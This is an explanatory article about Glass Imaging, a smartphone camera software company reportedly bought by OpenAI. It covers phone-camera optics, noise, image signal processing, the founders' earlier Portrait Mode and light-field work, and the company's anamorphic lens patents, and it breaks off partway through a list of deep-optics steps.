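# Glass Imaging's neural camera technology and its purchase by OpenAI

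## What was Glass Imaging, and why do small cameras take poor pictures?

Glass Imaging was a startup in Los Altos, California, that made image-processing software for smartphone cameras. Two former Apple engineers, Ziv Attar and Tom Bishop, founded it in 2019. Its main product, GlassAI, is a neural network (a program trained on examples) fitted to one camera. It processes images in a single pass, while phones ordinarily use separate stages (Riley, *OpenAI reportedly buys AI camera startup Glass Imaging for more than $300M*, 2026). According to *OpenAI buys camera startup Glass Imaging for over $300m* (Constantin, 2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 14 September 2026 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had bought the company at a valuation above $300 million. Neither company had announced the purchase.

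The software exists because a lens and sensor small enough for a phone produce a bad image. In CXOTalk's *Ex-Apple Engineers*, an interview with both founders, Attar described the unprocessed image from a phone's sensor, which most phone owners never see. He said it has coloured speckles all over the frame, soft detail, and purple, blue and green fringes around black print on white paper.

### From the scene to RAW data

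Every point in a scene sends light in many directions. To form a picture, a camera has to bring the light from each point to its own spot on the sensor. A pinhole does this by blocking nearly all of the light, which gives a sharp but very dark image (Chugunov, 2025, *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography*). A lens collects light across a wider opening, the aperture, and bends it back towards a point. Phone lenses need a stack of around a dozen tiny elements to do this well.

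Photographers describe the aperture by its F-number, the focal length divided by the aperture's diameter. A smaller number means a wider opening. The light reaching each square millimetre of the sensor varies with the inverse square of the F-number, so a lens at F/2 delivers four times as much as one at F/4.

The sensor is a grid of photodiodes, one per pixel, which turn photons into electric charge. A converter turns each charge into a number. The pixel pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring pixels, measured in micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre).

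An ordinary photodiode does not distinguish colours, so manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, called the colour filter array (CFA), and each pixel measures only one colour. The usual mosaic is the Bayer pattern, which Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975. It repeats a two-by-two square of one red, one blue and two green filters. *The Need for Neural ISP in the Small-Pixel Era* (Li, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Glass Imaging's own staff, reports that many of today's 200-megapixel sensors use a coarser mosaic called Hex Bayer. In Hex Bayer, each colour covers a block of four by four pixels, and the pattern repeats every eight pixels instead of every two.

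The large blocks let a phone add up sixteen neighbouring pixels of the same colour and treat them as one big pixel, which reduces 200 megapixels to 12.5. Judd Heape, a camera executive at the phone-chip maker Qualcomm, said phone makers had so often limited their output to 12 megapixels because this gave better light sensitivity and lower noise (Qualcomm, 2024).

The converter outputs one number per pixel, each for a single colour, and these numbers are the RAW data. A typical phone sensor distinguishes 1,024 levels of brightness per pixel, while a DSLR (the larger camera with interchangeable lenses that professionals long favoured) distinguishes 4,096 to 16,384, according to *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021).

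### Noise and blur

Photons arrive at random, so the number a pixel collects varies from one exposure to the next. If the average is N, the typical deviation is √N. This variation is called shot noise, and better electronics can't remove it. It makes the reading uncertain by 1% at 10,000 photons and by 10% at 100. The sensor's circuits add read noise. If the read noise is σ electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is N / √(N + σ²).

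Small cameras are therefore noisy mostly because they collect little light. Delbracio and colleagues put a phone's sensor at roughly 5 by 4 mm and a full-frame DSLR's at 36 by 24 mm, about 43 times the area, and estimate that a phone's small aperture cuts the light it collects to around a hundredth of a DSLR's. Phone sensors have grown since, but one with 200 million pixels at a pitch of 0.56 µm still covers only about 63 square millimetres, a fourteenth of full frame. The difference in pixel size is larger. A DSLR pixel 4 µm across has about fifty times the area of a 0.56 µm pixel, so in the same illumination its signal-to-noise ratio is about seven times as high.

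Chugunov describes three ways to brighten a dim picture, each with a drawback. A wider aperture narrows the range of distances in focus. A longer exposure blurs anything that moves. Higher gain, the ISO setting on a camera, multiplies the noise along with the signal, so their ratio stays the same. Most phones have a fixed aperture, so only the exposure time and gain can be adjusted.

Blur comes from the lens, which does not bring all rays from a point back to a single point. Opticians call these failures aberrations. In spherical aberration, rays through the rim and the middle of the lens focus at different distances. Coma stretches points near the edge of the picture into comet shapes, and astigmatism focuses lines running in different directions at different depths. Chromatic aberration focuses different wavelengths in different places, which causes the coloured fringes around Attar's black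 print. A dozen lens elements reduce these errors but do not eliminate them.

Diffraction would blur the picture even if the lens were perfect. Light is a wave, so it spreads when it passes through an opening, and it spreads more at higher F-numbers. A perfect lens focuses a point of light into a small disc about 2.44 × wavelength × F-number across, with faint rings around it.

Aberration and diffraction determine the point spread function (PSF), the blurred spot that a camera records for a single point of light. The sensor receives a scene with every point replaced by its spot. The recorded image is y = k ∗ x + n, where x is the sharp scene, k is the PSF, ∗ is convolution (which blurs the scene with the PSF), and n is the noise. The PSF changes from the centre of the frame to the corners and from one colour to the next.

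Engineers measure sharpness by photographing patterns of light and dark lines. Blur turns black and white lines into two greys, which become more alike as the lines get finer. MTF50 is the fineness, in cycles per millimetre on the sensor (one cycle is a dark line and a light one), at which contrast has fallen to half. Li and colleagues measure it on the processed image, as is common, so a higher MTF50 may come from a better lens or from software that raises contrast.

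### What a conventional image signal processor does

The image signal processor (ISP) is the hardware and software that turn RAW data into a finished picture. Engineers have traditionally built it as a chain of separate algorithms, one for each stage, according to the abstract of *Transitioning to the Neural ISP*, a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The order of the stages differs somewhat between manufacturers. The chain starts with what *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists as raw preprocessing and defective-pixel correction. The ISP subtracts the small value that a pixel records in total darkness and fills in dead pixels from their neighbours. It also brightens the corners of the image, where the lens delivers less light.

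Demosaicing comes next. At a red pixel, the ISP estimates green and blue from nearby pixels that measured those colours, giving more weight to neighbours on the same side of an edge. Delbracio and colleagues point out that two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital photograph are estimated this way. Hex Bayer makes estimation harder because the gaps between red readings in a row are four pixels wide, compared with one in the Bayer pattern. Many such sensors also share one microlens among four pixels, which gives each of the four a slightly different PSF. Wrong estimates appear as false colours and as moiré, spurious bands across fine stripes. Later stages receive measured and estimated values in the same form, with nothing to distinguish them.

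Noise reduction averages each pixel with others that resemble it, either nearby or elsewhere in the picture. Noise and fine texture both consist of small differences between neighbouring pixels, so a strong filter removes the texture of hair, grass and fabric along with the noise, while a weak one leaves noise in the picture. Manufacturers set the strength according to the look they prefer.

Phones also take several RAW frames in a quick burst, align them and merge them by averaging. If nothing moves, noise falls with the square root of the number of frames, so nine frames cut it to a third. Google's HDR+, one of the first burst methods to reach the mass market, merges two to eight RAW frames before demosaicing. Qualcomm advertises a low-light mode that combines 30 frames taken in one second. When people or leaves move, bad alignment leaves ghosts. To guard against them, HDR+ compares small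 tiles of the frames. Where two tiles differ by more than noise would explain, it keeps mainly the reference frame, and that patch stays noisier. Merging does little to reduce lens blur, since every frame has it.

The ISP usually sharpens a picture with an unsharp mask. It blurs a copy of the picture, subtracts the copy from the original to isolate the edges, and adds a portion of the difference back: output = input + a × (input − blurred input), where a sets the strength. This makes the picture look crisper by increasing contrast at the edges, but it also amplifies any noise that survived the earlier filter, and it cannot restore lost detail.

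Colour and tone adjustments come towards the end, although white balance often comes earlier. White balance divides each colour channel by the estimated colour of the lighting, so white paper looks white under a yellow lamp. Another step converts the sensor's reds, greens and blues into standard ones. Manufacturers then apply tables that give their phones' photos a characteristic look, and may employ "golden eye" experts to adjust them. A tone curve reduces the 1,024 or more levels of the RAW data to the 256 or so that an image file holds, and JPEG compression discards a little more information.

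Each stage receives only the output of the one before, so information lost early can't be recovered later. Suppose a phone photographs a finely woven grey cloth and then a sheet of plain grey card, and the noise filter smooths both into the same flat grey. The sharpening stage then receives identical numbers for both and produces identical pictures, whatever its settings. The general form of this is the data processing inequality from information theory. If a stage computes Z from Y alone, then Z contains no more information about the scene X than Y does, or I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). A later stage could still add a plausible weave, but that weave would not come from the photograph.

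*A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) treats tone mapping and colour correction as reversible in its baseline ISP, and identifies demosaicing and noise reduction as the main sources of distortion before compression. Those are the two stages that work on the finest detail, and in a conventional ISP they run without any description of the lens.

Software needs such a description to undo the blur. If the PSF reduces a line pattern to a tenth of its contrast, software can restore the pattern by multiplying it by ten. This also multiplies noise at the same level of detail by ten, so the method works only where the signal is still well above the noise. Filtering out noise first may remove the faint pattern, while filtering afterwards means dealing with amplified noise. This interaction is the main reason to handle demosaicing, noise and blur together, as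 GlassAI does. Li and colleagues say ordinary ISPs lack PSF-based blur correction because earlier phones had limited computing power.

### The trade-off that small pixels force

Phone makers keep shrinking pixels in order to fit more of them onto a sensor of about the same size, above all in telephoto cameras, where buyers want to enlarge distant things. Diffraction does not shrink with the pixels. Take green light at 550 nanometres (0.55 µm) and a lens at F/2.6. The diffraction spot is 2.44 × 0.55 × 2.6 ≈ 3.5 µm across, or six pixels of 0.56 µm. These are the figures for the telephoto cameras of the Xiaomi 15 Ultra and the Honor Magic8 Pro. Applied to other telephoto specifications that Li and colleagues took from the phone database GSMArena, the same formula gives:

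| Phone (telephoto camera) | Pixel pitch | F-number | Diffraction spot | Spot in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 7 Plus | 1.0 µm | 2.8 | 3.8 µm | 3.8 |
| Galaxy S20 Ultra | 0.8 µm | 3.5 | 4.7 µm | 5.9 |
| Pixel 8 Pro | 0.7 µm | 2.8 | 3.8 µm | 5.4 |
| Honor Magic8 Pro | 0.56 µm | 2.6 | 3.5 µm | 6.2 |
| Oppo Find X9 Pro | 0.5 µm | 2.1 | 2.8 µm | 5.6 |

Most of the light in a spot six pixels wide falls near its centre, so the spot's width overstates how much detail is lost. Line patterns give a fairer measure. A grid of 0.56 µm pixels can record at most 893 cycles per millimetre, with one line per pixel. A perfect lens at F/2.6 passes nothing finer than 1 / (wavelength × F-number), or about 700 cycles per millimetre, and its contrast falls to half at about 280. Detail between 280 and 700 reaches the sensor faintly, and good software can help most in this range.

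If the pixels shrink to 0.35 µm and the lens stays the same, the spot covers ten pixels and each pixel receives only 39% of the light it had before. Widening the aperture to about F/1.6 fixes both problems, because the spot's width in pixels and the light per pixel both depend on the F-number divided by the pixel pitch.

But the aperture is now 1.6 times as wide, and the added light passes through the rim of the lens, where rays arrive at steep angles and focus worst. If the lens design is otherwise unchanged, the blur from simple spherical aberration grows with the cube of the aperture's diameter, so it roughly quadruples, while the diffraction spot shrinks by just over a third. A designer can correct some of this blur with more or better elements, but that makes the lens thicker and more expensive. Li and colleagues call the resulting limit the "telephoto physics wall". In their simulation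 of a camera with 0.55 µm pixels at F/2.6, a conventional ISP reached an MTF50 of 191 cycles per millimetre horizontally and 175 vertically, well short of the roughly 280 that diffraction alone would allow.

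## What did the founders bring from Apple and from their earlier work?

Before Apple, Attar worked on camera hardware and Bishop did academic research on repairing blurred pictures. At Apple, both worked on Portrait Mode, the iPhone feature that keeps a person sharp and blurs the background, before founding Glass Imaging.

### Attar and LinX Imaging

Attar was a senior optics specialist at the Israeli defence company Rafael before he and Andrey Tovchigrechko started LinX Imaging, a maker of miniature cameras. Tovchigrechko had led a team of algorithm developers at Samsung, according to the Apple news site iClarified. Both iClarified and SiliconANGLE date LinX's founding to 2011, but Globes' *Apple acquires Israeli co LinX Imaging for $20m* gives 2009. LinX was a small company that had raised several million dollars, and Attar's father was a shareholder.

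LinX built multi-aperture cameras, which use several small sensors instead of a larger one, according to MacRumors' *A Look at LinX Camera Technology That Could Appear in Future iOS* (2015). This makes the camera thinner because, for a given field of view, a lens's focal length is proportional to the width of the sensor behind it. Four sensors, each half as wide and half as tall as a full-size one, have the same total area and collect the same total light at the same F-number, but each needs only half the focal length. LinX advertised modules nearly half the height of a standard phone camera.

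The lenses in LinX's cameras sit side by side, so each captures the scene from a slightly different position, and near objects shift more between the views than distant ones. To merge the pictures, software has to correct for these shifts by working out how far away everything is. The cameras could therefore supply a distance map along with the photo. In 2015, a year and a half before Apple released Portrait Mode, iClarified listed automatic background removal and refocusing among the uses for these maps.

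Apple bought LinX in April 2015 for close to $20 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *Apple buys LinX, hinting at thinner cameras in future iPhones*. Apple said only that it buys smaller technology companies from time to time and generally does not discuss its plans. Any link between LinX's modules and the iPhone's dual camera is therefore an inference from the timing and the similar technology.

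### Bishop's research on blur

Bishop studied engineering at Cambridge and completed a doctorate on blind image deconvolution at the University of Edinburgh in 2008, according to Bishop's academic page, *Tom Bishop*. Deconvolution means recovering the sharp scene x from the recording y = k ∗ x + n. "Blind" means that nobody has measured the PSF, k, so the method has to estimate it from the blurred picture too. Many combinations of x and k can fit the same picture. For example, a soft grey edge could be a sharp edge seen through a bad lens or a soft shadow seen through a good one. The method needs a prior, a statistical description of what photographs usually look like, to choose between them. Bishop developed a prior intended to restore texture and fine detail.

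As a postdoctoral researcher at Heriot-Watt University, Bishop worked with Paolo Favaro on light-field cameras. These have an array of tiny lenses, called microlenses, just in front of the sensor. Each microlens covers several pixels, and each of those pixels receives light from a different part of the main lens. One exposure contains many slightly different views of the scene, which software can use to estimate distances or refocus the picture afterwards. The drawback is low resolution. The usual method produces one pixel per microlens, which can turn a 16-megapixel exposure into an image of only 60,000 pixels.

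In *Light Field Superresolution* (2009), Bishop, Zanetti and Favaro tried to recover some of the missing detail. They worked out the PSF of the whole camera, main lens and microlenses together, for a point at any distance. This let them write the recording as l = Hr, where r is the brightness of each point in the scene, l is the list of pixel values, and H is a large matrix that describes how the light from each point spreads over the sensor. H depends on how far away the points are, so they estimated a depth map before solving for r with a prior for texture. They tested the method on simulated images and on photos from a camera they had built.

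Their model left out diffraction. The method also recovers the least detail at the distance where the main lens is in focus, because light from each point there reaches only one microlens and there are no extra views to combine.

By 2012 Bishop had moved to Anthropics Technology, a London software company unrelated to the AI company Anthropic. Bishop and Favaro (2012), *The Light Field Camera*, a longer study of the same kind of camera, lists the company as his affiliation. He joined Apple in 2013 and stayed until 2018.

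### How Portrait Mode works

Apple released Portrait Mode with iOS 10.1 in October 2016, for the iPhone 7 Plus. It imitates the blurred background of photos taken with large cameras. A lens focuses on one distance, and a point at any other distance spreads into a disc on the sensor. A wider aperture makes the disc larger. A phone's aperture is about 2 mm across, so most of the scene stays fairly sharp. Portrait Mode calculates the blur that a larger lens would have produced, which requires the distance to each part of the scene.

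The iPhone 7 Plus has two 12-megapixel cameras side by side, with fields of view equivalent to those of 28 mm and 56 mm lenses on a full-frame camera. Brad Ford, of Apple's camera software team, described how the phone uses them to measure depth in *Capturing Depth in iPhone Photography* (2017), a talk for app developers. Both cameras take a picture at the same moment. The portrait uses the narrower telephoto view, and the phone zooms the wide picture to match. Each lens bends straight lines differently, so software corrects both pictures using calibration data. It then looks for the same features in both. Because the cameras point in the same direction, a feature's position can differ between the pictures only along one known line, which shortens the search.

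The distance a feature has moved between the two pictures is its disparity. Let b be the baseline, the distance between the two lenses, and Z the distance to the object. These form two sides of a long triangle outside the camera. Inside the camera, the disparity d and the focal length f form a small triangle of the same shape, so d / f = b / Z, or:

disparity = focal length × baseline / distance

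A 28 mm-equivalent lens on a 12-megapixel sensor has a focal length of about 3,280 pixels. If two such lenses are 10 mm apart, an object 1 m away shifts by 3,280 × 0.01 / 1 ≈ 33 pixels between their images, and one 5 m away shifts by about 7. Calculating distance from the shift in every part of the picture gives a depth map, an image in which each value represents a distance.

The last step is the blur. A real lens focused at distance S spreads a point at distance Z into a disc about f × A × |1/S − 1/Z| pixels wide, where A is the diameter of the aperture. Disparity also varies with 1/Z, so the disc is simply A/b times the difference in disparity between the point and the subject. To imitate a 28 mm lens at F/1.4, whose aperture is 20 mm across, the software would double that difference. For a subject 1 m away:

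| Distance | Disparity | Distance error from a one-pixel mismatch | Width of blur disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32.8 pixels | 3 cm | 0 |
| 2 m | 16.4 pixels | 12 cm | 33 pixels |
| 5 m | 6.6 pixels | 76 cm | 52 pixels |
| 10 m | 3.3 pixels | 3 m | 59 pixels |

The phone's own 2 mm aperture would blur the background at 5 m by only about 5 pixels. The table also shows why a rough depth map is good enough. At 10 m, a one-pixel matching error puts the depth off by about 3 m but changes the blur disc by only two pixels, which few people would notice.

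Ford described a second kind of error that also does little harm. The lenses in an iPhone move because the stabiliser shifts them to counter shaky hands, gravity makes them sag, and the focusing mechanism hangs on springs. If the phone misplaces the centre of one lens by two pixels, every disparity is wrong by two pixels, and an object 5 m away can appear to be 7.2 m away. But the blur depends on the difference between two disparities, so the error cancels when the software subtracts one from the other.

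Some parts of a picture give no usable match. A blank white wall has nothing to compare, and noise hides features in dim light. Ford said that the phone can fill these holes from the surrounding depth values. *Depth Map Calculation in a Stereo Camera System* (Molgaard and Bishop, 2017), an Apple patent application, describes another way to handle surfaces that are hard to match. The method uses blur as a clue to distance. For each of a set of possible distances, it shifts the first picture by the expected disparity, blurs the second by the expected difference in focus, and subtracts one from the other. Each pixel gets the distance at which the two pictures agree best.

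Faces need special treatment, since a small error in the depth map could leave one eye sharp and the other soft. *Image Adjustments Based on Depth of Field Estimations* (2018), a patent application that names Attar, Molgaard, Hubel and colleagues, proposed finding the face first and giving all of it one depth, regardless of the depth map's values. The blur then increases with the difference in depth from the face, both behind and in front of it.

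### Why hair goes wrong

A human hair is about 0.08 mm thick. At 1 m, with the focal length used above, it covers about a quarter of a pixel. The pixel therefore records a mixture of hair and background, but the depth map stores only one distance for it. If the map assigns the background's distance, the software blurs the hair away. If it assigns the person's distance, a rim of sharp background remains around the head. A real lens blurs the light from the background before it reaches the sensor, and the hair in front stays sharp. To imitate this, software would have to separate the two colours within the pixel and blur only the background's.

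The depth map is also much coarser than the photo. For live preview, the iPhone 7 Plus produced a map of 320 by 240 values. Ford said still photos got more than twice that resolution. The photo is about 4,000 pixels across, so even 800 depth values per row would provide only one for every five pixels.

The edge of the head is also where matching is hardest, because each camera sees some background that the subject hides from the other. With a person at 1 m and a wall at 5 m, the strip of wall that only one camera sees is about 26 pixels wide, which is the difference between the two disparities. The software has nothing to match in that strip, so it has to guess right next to the outline that viewers look at most closely.

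Software also blurs bright lights poorly, because a pixel at its maximum value doesn't record how bright the light really was. A street lamp that a large lens would spread into a bright disc becomes a dull smudge. In *Focal Stack Compositing for Depth of Field Control* (2012), Jacobs, Baek and Levoy avoided this problem, and part of the one with mixed pixels, by taking their blur from real photographs focused at other distances. Bishop and three Apple colleagues later proposed a similar method.

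Other companies ran into the same limits. *Synthetic Depth-of-Field with a Single-Camera Mobile Phone* (Wadhwa, Garg and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google's Pixel 2 used a single rear camera, a neural network that outlined the person, and a rough depth map from the sensor's focusing pixels to blur backgrounds. Google's *Portrait mode on the Pixel 2 and Pixel 2 XL smartphones* (2017) explains that an outline alone cannot determine how much to blur each part of the background. It also concedes that artificial blur differs from optical blur, though it "looks similar to most people". Apple improved the edges in iOS 11, but Bishop told Computer Vision News (*Glass Imaging*, 2022) that hair against a complicated background still produced visible errors.

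### Who built it

According to the founders' CXOTalk biographies, Attar led Portrait Mode and its successors, among other projects, and Bishop developed core technology for it. The host introduced them as the engineers who "created" the feature. Apple's patent filings show that both men worked on closely related problems, but not who was in charge or which methods the iPhone used.

Besides the two filings on depth and faces, three more each name one of the founders. *Photo-realistic Shallow Depth-of-Field Rendering from Focal Stacks* (Bishop, Lindskog and colleagues, 2017) describes taking several frames focused at different distances. For each pixel of the subject, the phone picks a frame where the subject is sharp. For each background pixel, it picks one whose natural blur matches that of a chosen SLR camera. *Single And Multi-Camera Calibration* (Darling, Bishop and colleagues, 2017) covers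 the measurements a pair of cameras needs, and mentions artificial background blur as one use. *Enhancing Spatial Resolution in a Stereo Camera Imaging System* (Attar, Hubel and colleagues, 2018) describes pairing an ordinary colour sensor with one that has colour filters on only a minority of its pixels.

| Filing | Founder named | Inventors | First filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molgaard and Bishop, on depth maps | Bishop | 2 | September 2015 |
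| Bishop and colleagues, on focal stacks | Bishop | 4 | September 2015 |
| Darling and colleagues, on calibration | Bishop | 9 | September 2015 |
| Molgaard and colleagues, on faces | Attar | 4 | September 2016 |
| Attar and colleagues, on sparse colour | Attar | 4 | March 2017 |

Bishop's three filings came less than five months after Apple bought LinX, and two of them already describe a wide and a telephoto lens working together. The filing on faces came the day before Apple announced the iPhone 7 Plus. These filings fit the founders' account, though a patent is poor evidence of what a company sells. When the focal-stack application became public, AppleInsider's *Apple patent filing sheds light on iPhone 7 Plus Portrait Mode* suggested that it might explain how the feature worked. Ford's talk a few months later described a different method, which used one picture from each camera, a depth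 map, and blur added by software. The photography blog Prolost had reported a similar method in the test version, which sorted the scene into nine depth levels.

The filings also show that many other people were involved. Claus Molgaard is named alongside one founder or the other on three of the five, and Paul Hubel also appears on three. No filing in the table names both founders. Alexander Lindskog worked with Bishop on focal stacks and calibration. He was also one of four inventors on *Shallow depth of field rendering* (Seely, Tao and colleagues, 2019), an Apple patent on artificial blur that names neither founder. A later application by Lindskog, Tao and Naaman, *Robust use of semantic segmentation in shallow depth of field rendering*, used automatic labelling of the picture's contents to correct errors in the depth map. Together these seven filings name 18 people. "Led" may well be accurate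 for Attar, but it rests on his own biography, and "created" credits two people with the work of a large team.

### What carried over to Glass Imaging

Calibration is the clearest link to Apple. Darling and colleagues photograph a test object and estimate both the lens's optical centre and the object's exact position, repeating the calculation until the estimates settle. They also propose using the owner's ordinary photos to recalibrate a phone after a fall. GlassAI, too, depends on laboratory measurements of the camera it will run on. In the CXOTalk interview, Attar said that the stabiliser, focusing errors and the distance to the subject change how a lens behaves, and the first two overlap with the problems Ford described. But Portrait Mode needs measurements of the geometry of two cameras (where each lens points and how it bends straight lines), while GlassAI needs measurements of each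 camera's blur and noise.

At Apple, the founders also gained experience working within a phone's limits. The iPhone 7 Plus could update its small preview depth map at most 24 times a second, and the rate fell to 15 when the video ran at 30 frames a second. GlassAI has more time for each picture, but a 12-megapixel photo has about 150 times as many pixels as that depth map has values. Bishop told CXOTalk that when he entered the field, deconvolution could take weeks on something like a supercomputer, and that Glass Imaging's software ran in under a second on a phone. He gave no like-for-like test, and much of that gain must come from faster chips.

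The main technical idea behind GlassAI predates either man's time at Apple. Bishop's doctorate and the light-field work both dealt with inverse problems, in which a scene is reconstructed from a degraded recording. The light-field paper is the closest precedent because it models a particular camera's PSF and uses the model to recover detail. In 2022 Bishop still named blind deconvolution and super-resolution as the methods Glass Imaging used. The company later began measuring each camera, which leaves much less of the blur to be estimated from the image, and a trained network now replaces the priors that Bishop once wrote by hand.

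Portrait Mode mostly does the opposite of restoring detail. Finding depth from two pictures is an inverse problem, but Portrait Mode then adds blur to a sharp photo, and that calculation always has an answer. Small mistakes are hard to see in a background that is meant to look soft. Removing blur amplifies noise, and a small mistake can change the shape of a letter on a sign. Success with Portrait Mode is therefore good evidence that the founders could help bring a difficult camera feature to a mass-market phone, but weak evidence that they could restore detail. Bishop's papers are better evidence of that, as is Attar's filing on sparse colour, which aimed for finer detail and less noise. The filing describes a second sensor in which most pixels have no colour filters and so do not need demosaicing. The few coloured pixels are used to fill in parts of the scene that the main camera cannot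 capture.

Bishop told Computer Vision News that Glass Imaging's own lenses would blur the background optically, without a depth map or errors in the outline around hair. The founders did not set out to improve Portrait Mode's software when they started the company.

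## What camera hardware did the company design?

The founders planned a phone camera with an anamorphic lens, which magnifies a scene by different amounts horizontally and vertically. Filmmakers have long used such lenses to squeeze a wide view onto ordinary film, and a second lens on the projector stretches the picture out again. Glass Imaging wanted to put a long, narrow sensor behind the lens and use software to stretch the image.

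### A long sensor in a thin phone

A phone is too thin for a large camera, but it has more room across its width and height. In the company's patent filings, a mirror behind the camera window turns the light through 90 degrees, sending it parallel to the screen to a sensor standing on edge. The phone's thickness then limits only the sensor's short side. *Forming Combined Image by Imaging System with Rotatable Reflector* (Attar, 2021) gives 5 to 15 mm as an example of that thickness, while the long side could be centimetres long. The aperture can be enlarged in the same way. A later application, *Imaging System with Tiltable Image Sensor* (2025), says that an aperture in a phone can be much larger if it doesn't have to be round.

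The proposed sensor measured 24 by 8 mm, compared with 7 by 5 mm in an iPhone, according to PetaPixel's *Startup Uses Anamorphic Lenses to Improve Smartphone Image Quality* (2022). That is 5.5 times the area. Few people want photos three times as wide as they are tall, so the lens halves the height of the scene relative to its width, and software then restores it. The final photo has the proportions of one from a 24 by 16 mm sensor.

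Such a lens has different horizontal and vertical focal lengths. To match the field of view of a 28 mm lens on a full-frame camera, it would need 18.7 mm horizontally and 9.3 mm vertically. The horizontal focal length is about twice the thickness of a phone, so the light path has to bend to fit inside.

The company's published figures for the improvement measure different things. In an article by LDV Capital, one of the startup's investors, Attar said that the sensors collected around nine times more light than traditional designs (*Glass Imaging To Enable Smartphone Cameras To Replace Professional DSLR Cameras*). Bishop told Computer Vision News that the figure was ten times. The company also claimed 11 times the imaging area of an iPhone, but that figure uses the 24 by 16 mm picture, whose area the software has doubled by stretching it.

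For a fixed field of view and exposure time, the light a camera collects from a scene depends on the area of its aperture. If the new lens had the same F-number as the old one in both directions, its aperture area would grow in proportion to the sensor's, by 5.5 times. Collecting nine times as much light would also require a lower F-number, such as F/1.4 instead of F/1.8. That is plausible, and nine times the light would triple the signal-to-noise ratio where shot noise dominates.

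With 2 µm pixels, the sensor would have 12,000 columns and 4,000 rows. Stretching the picture to 8,000 rows adds no measurements, so software would have to estimate the other 4,000. Closely spaced horizontal lines would be reproduced least accurately.

### Focus and background blur

PetaPixel listed three drawbacks: the lens could not zoom optically, and it produced strong distortions and aberrations. The company argued that cropping the picture from such a large sensor would still beat the zoom cameras on most phones. Attar said the designers had limited the distortions and aberrations in advance to ones that the software could correct.

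The third drawback was focusing. A simple lens focuses on a nearby object by moving away from the sensor by roughly the square of its focal length divided by the distance to the object. For an object 1 m away, the horizontal focal length above requires a movement of about 0.35 mm and the vertical one 0.09 mm. If the lens moves by the first amount, vertical detail is badly out of focus. In a 2023 filing, listed in IPQwery's *Glass Imaging Inc*, an index of the company's patents, the company tries to solve this by splitting the lens into a fixed group and a moving group. The moving group combines an ordinary symmetrical lens with non-symmetrical ones, positioned to keep astigmatism below a set limit at every focusing distance.

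The lens also changed the background blur. An out-of-focus point of light takes the shape of the aperture, so a wide, flat aperture turns a distant street lamp into an oval. Bishop had promoted natural background blur as an advantage over Portrait Mode, but the photographer John Aldred, in *Glass wants to make all smartphone lenses anamorphic*, called the ovals in one prototype picture "pretty freaky and unnatural". The ovals also lay at right angles to those familiar from films.

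### What the prototype showed

By 2022 the company had working cameras. An article from LDV Capital, which led a $2.2 million funding round, describes a visit to the company's office after LDV had invested. The visitor watched a module the size of a little finger, wired to an iPad, photograph a licence plate a block and a half away. The visitor judged the picture better than one from a large Nikon on a tripod.

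Glass Imaging also released pictures comparing its prototype with an iPhone 13 Pro Max. PetaPixel reported a stark improvement on every visible measure, and according to captions in Computer Vision News, both cameras shot from the same distance. The comparisons show that the prototype worked and could beat a good phone, at least in scenes the company chose, but not how much the anamorphic lens contributed. Any camera with a sensor 5.5 times as large should beat the iPhone, and a neural network had also processed the prototype's pictures.

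Aldred reported that the company had moved on to phone-sized devices, and expected a product to take at least a couple of years.

### From a moving mirror to a fixed lens

In the founders' first design, the mirror instead rotates to scan the scene onto the sensor strip by strip. Attar's patent on this design goes back to a provisional application of December 2019. In one example from the patent, a sensor of 24,000 by 6,000 pixels captures the top, middle and bottom of a scene in turn. Software then joins the strips into a picture of 24,000 by 18,000 pixels, or 432 megapixels.

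Scanning shortens the exposure, however. Video at 25 frames a second allows 40 milliseconds for each frame, but the mirror has to move and settle between strips, which leaves about 10 milliseconds of exposure for each strip. A camera that captures the whole scene at once could use nearly all 40, so scanning loses about three quarters of the light from each point. Objects can also move between strips. Attar proposed overlapping the strips by 10 to 300 rows of pixels to help correct the joins.

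The same patent mentions an anamorphic lens as an option, one that would fit a scene with 4:3 proportions onto an 8:3 sensor. Once a lens can squeeze in the whole scene, the mirror no longer has to scan. IPQwery's index has 14 filings in all, many of them American and international versions of the same invention:

| Invention | First filed | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating mirror | December 2019 | Scans a scene onto a long sensor in strips |
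| Movable non-symmetrical lens | April 2023 | Focuses an anamorphic lens in both directions |
| Interlocking lens mounts | November 2023 | Stop anamorphic elements from rotating out of line |
| Strip of apertures | August 2024 | Slides different openings into the light's path |
| Variable aperture | August 2024 | Squeezes a soft layer between two clear sheets to resize the opening |
| Tiltable sensor | August 2024 | Lines up the focus of cameras that point in different directions |

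All 14 patent filings concern hardware. The three US patents already granted cover the rotating mirror, and the August 2024 filings show that the company was still designing cameras two years after it presented the prototype.

### Why software reached the market first

The anamorphic lens is not known to have been sold. Aggarwal (2026), a deep-optics engineer at Glass Imaging, still calls it a prototype in company slides. The company's software was in use in the Honor 600 phone's zoom camera by June 2026, according to PetaPixel's *Years in the Making, Glass Imaging Is Delivering on its Promise* (2026).

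The founders have not publicly explained this order in detail, but the commercial reasons are easy to guess. A phone maker can add software to a camera it already buys, but the anamorphic camera needs an unusual sensor, new lens moulds, a new focusing mechanism and space inside the phone. LDV Capital wrote that its main question before investing was whether the product could fit smartphone supply chains and production cycles, and Aldred doubted that phone companies would adopt it.

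The company kept the plan. Attar told CXOTalk that its longer-term goal was hardware changes that only AI makes possible. In June 2025 it was offering GlassAI for existing devices and a combined lens and software system for new ones, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Glass Imaging Secures US$20 Million*. The combined system had a sensor twice the size of those in current phones, down from the 5.5 times claimed in 2022. Phone sensors had grown in the meantime, so both figures could describe a sensor of about the same size.

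### Deep optics

Engineers normally design a lens first, making its spots of light as small as they can, and then write software for the pictures it takes. Deep optics designs both together. Attar said in 2022 that Glass Imaging had begun building a tool for this, and Aggarwal's slides set out the procedure. Let θ stand for the numbers that describe the lens, such as the curvature and spacing of its surfaces, and w for the weights of the network. The computer then repeats five steps:

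1. It simulates the lens by tracing rays through it, which gives the PSF, k(θ), at many places in the frame and for several colours.
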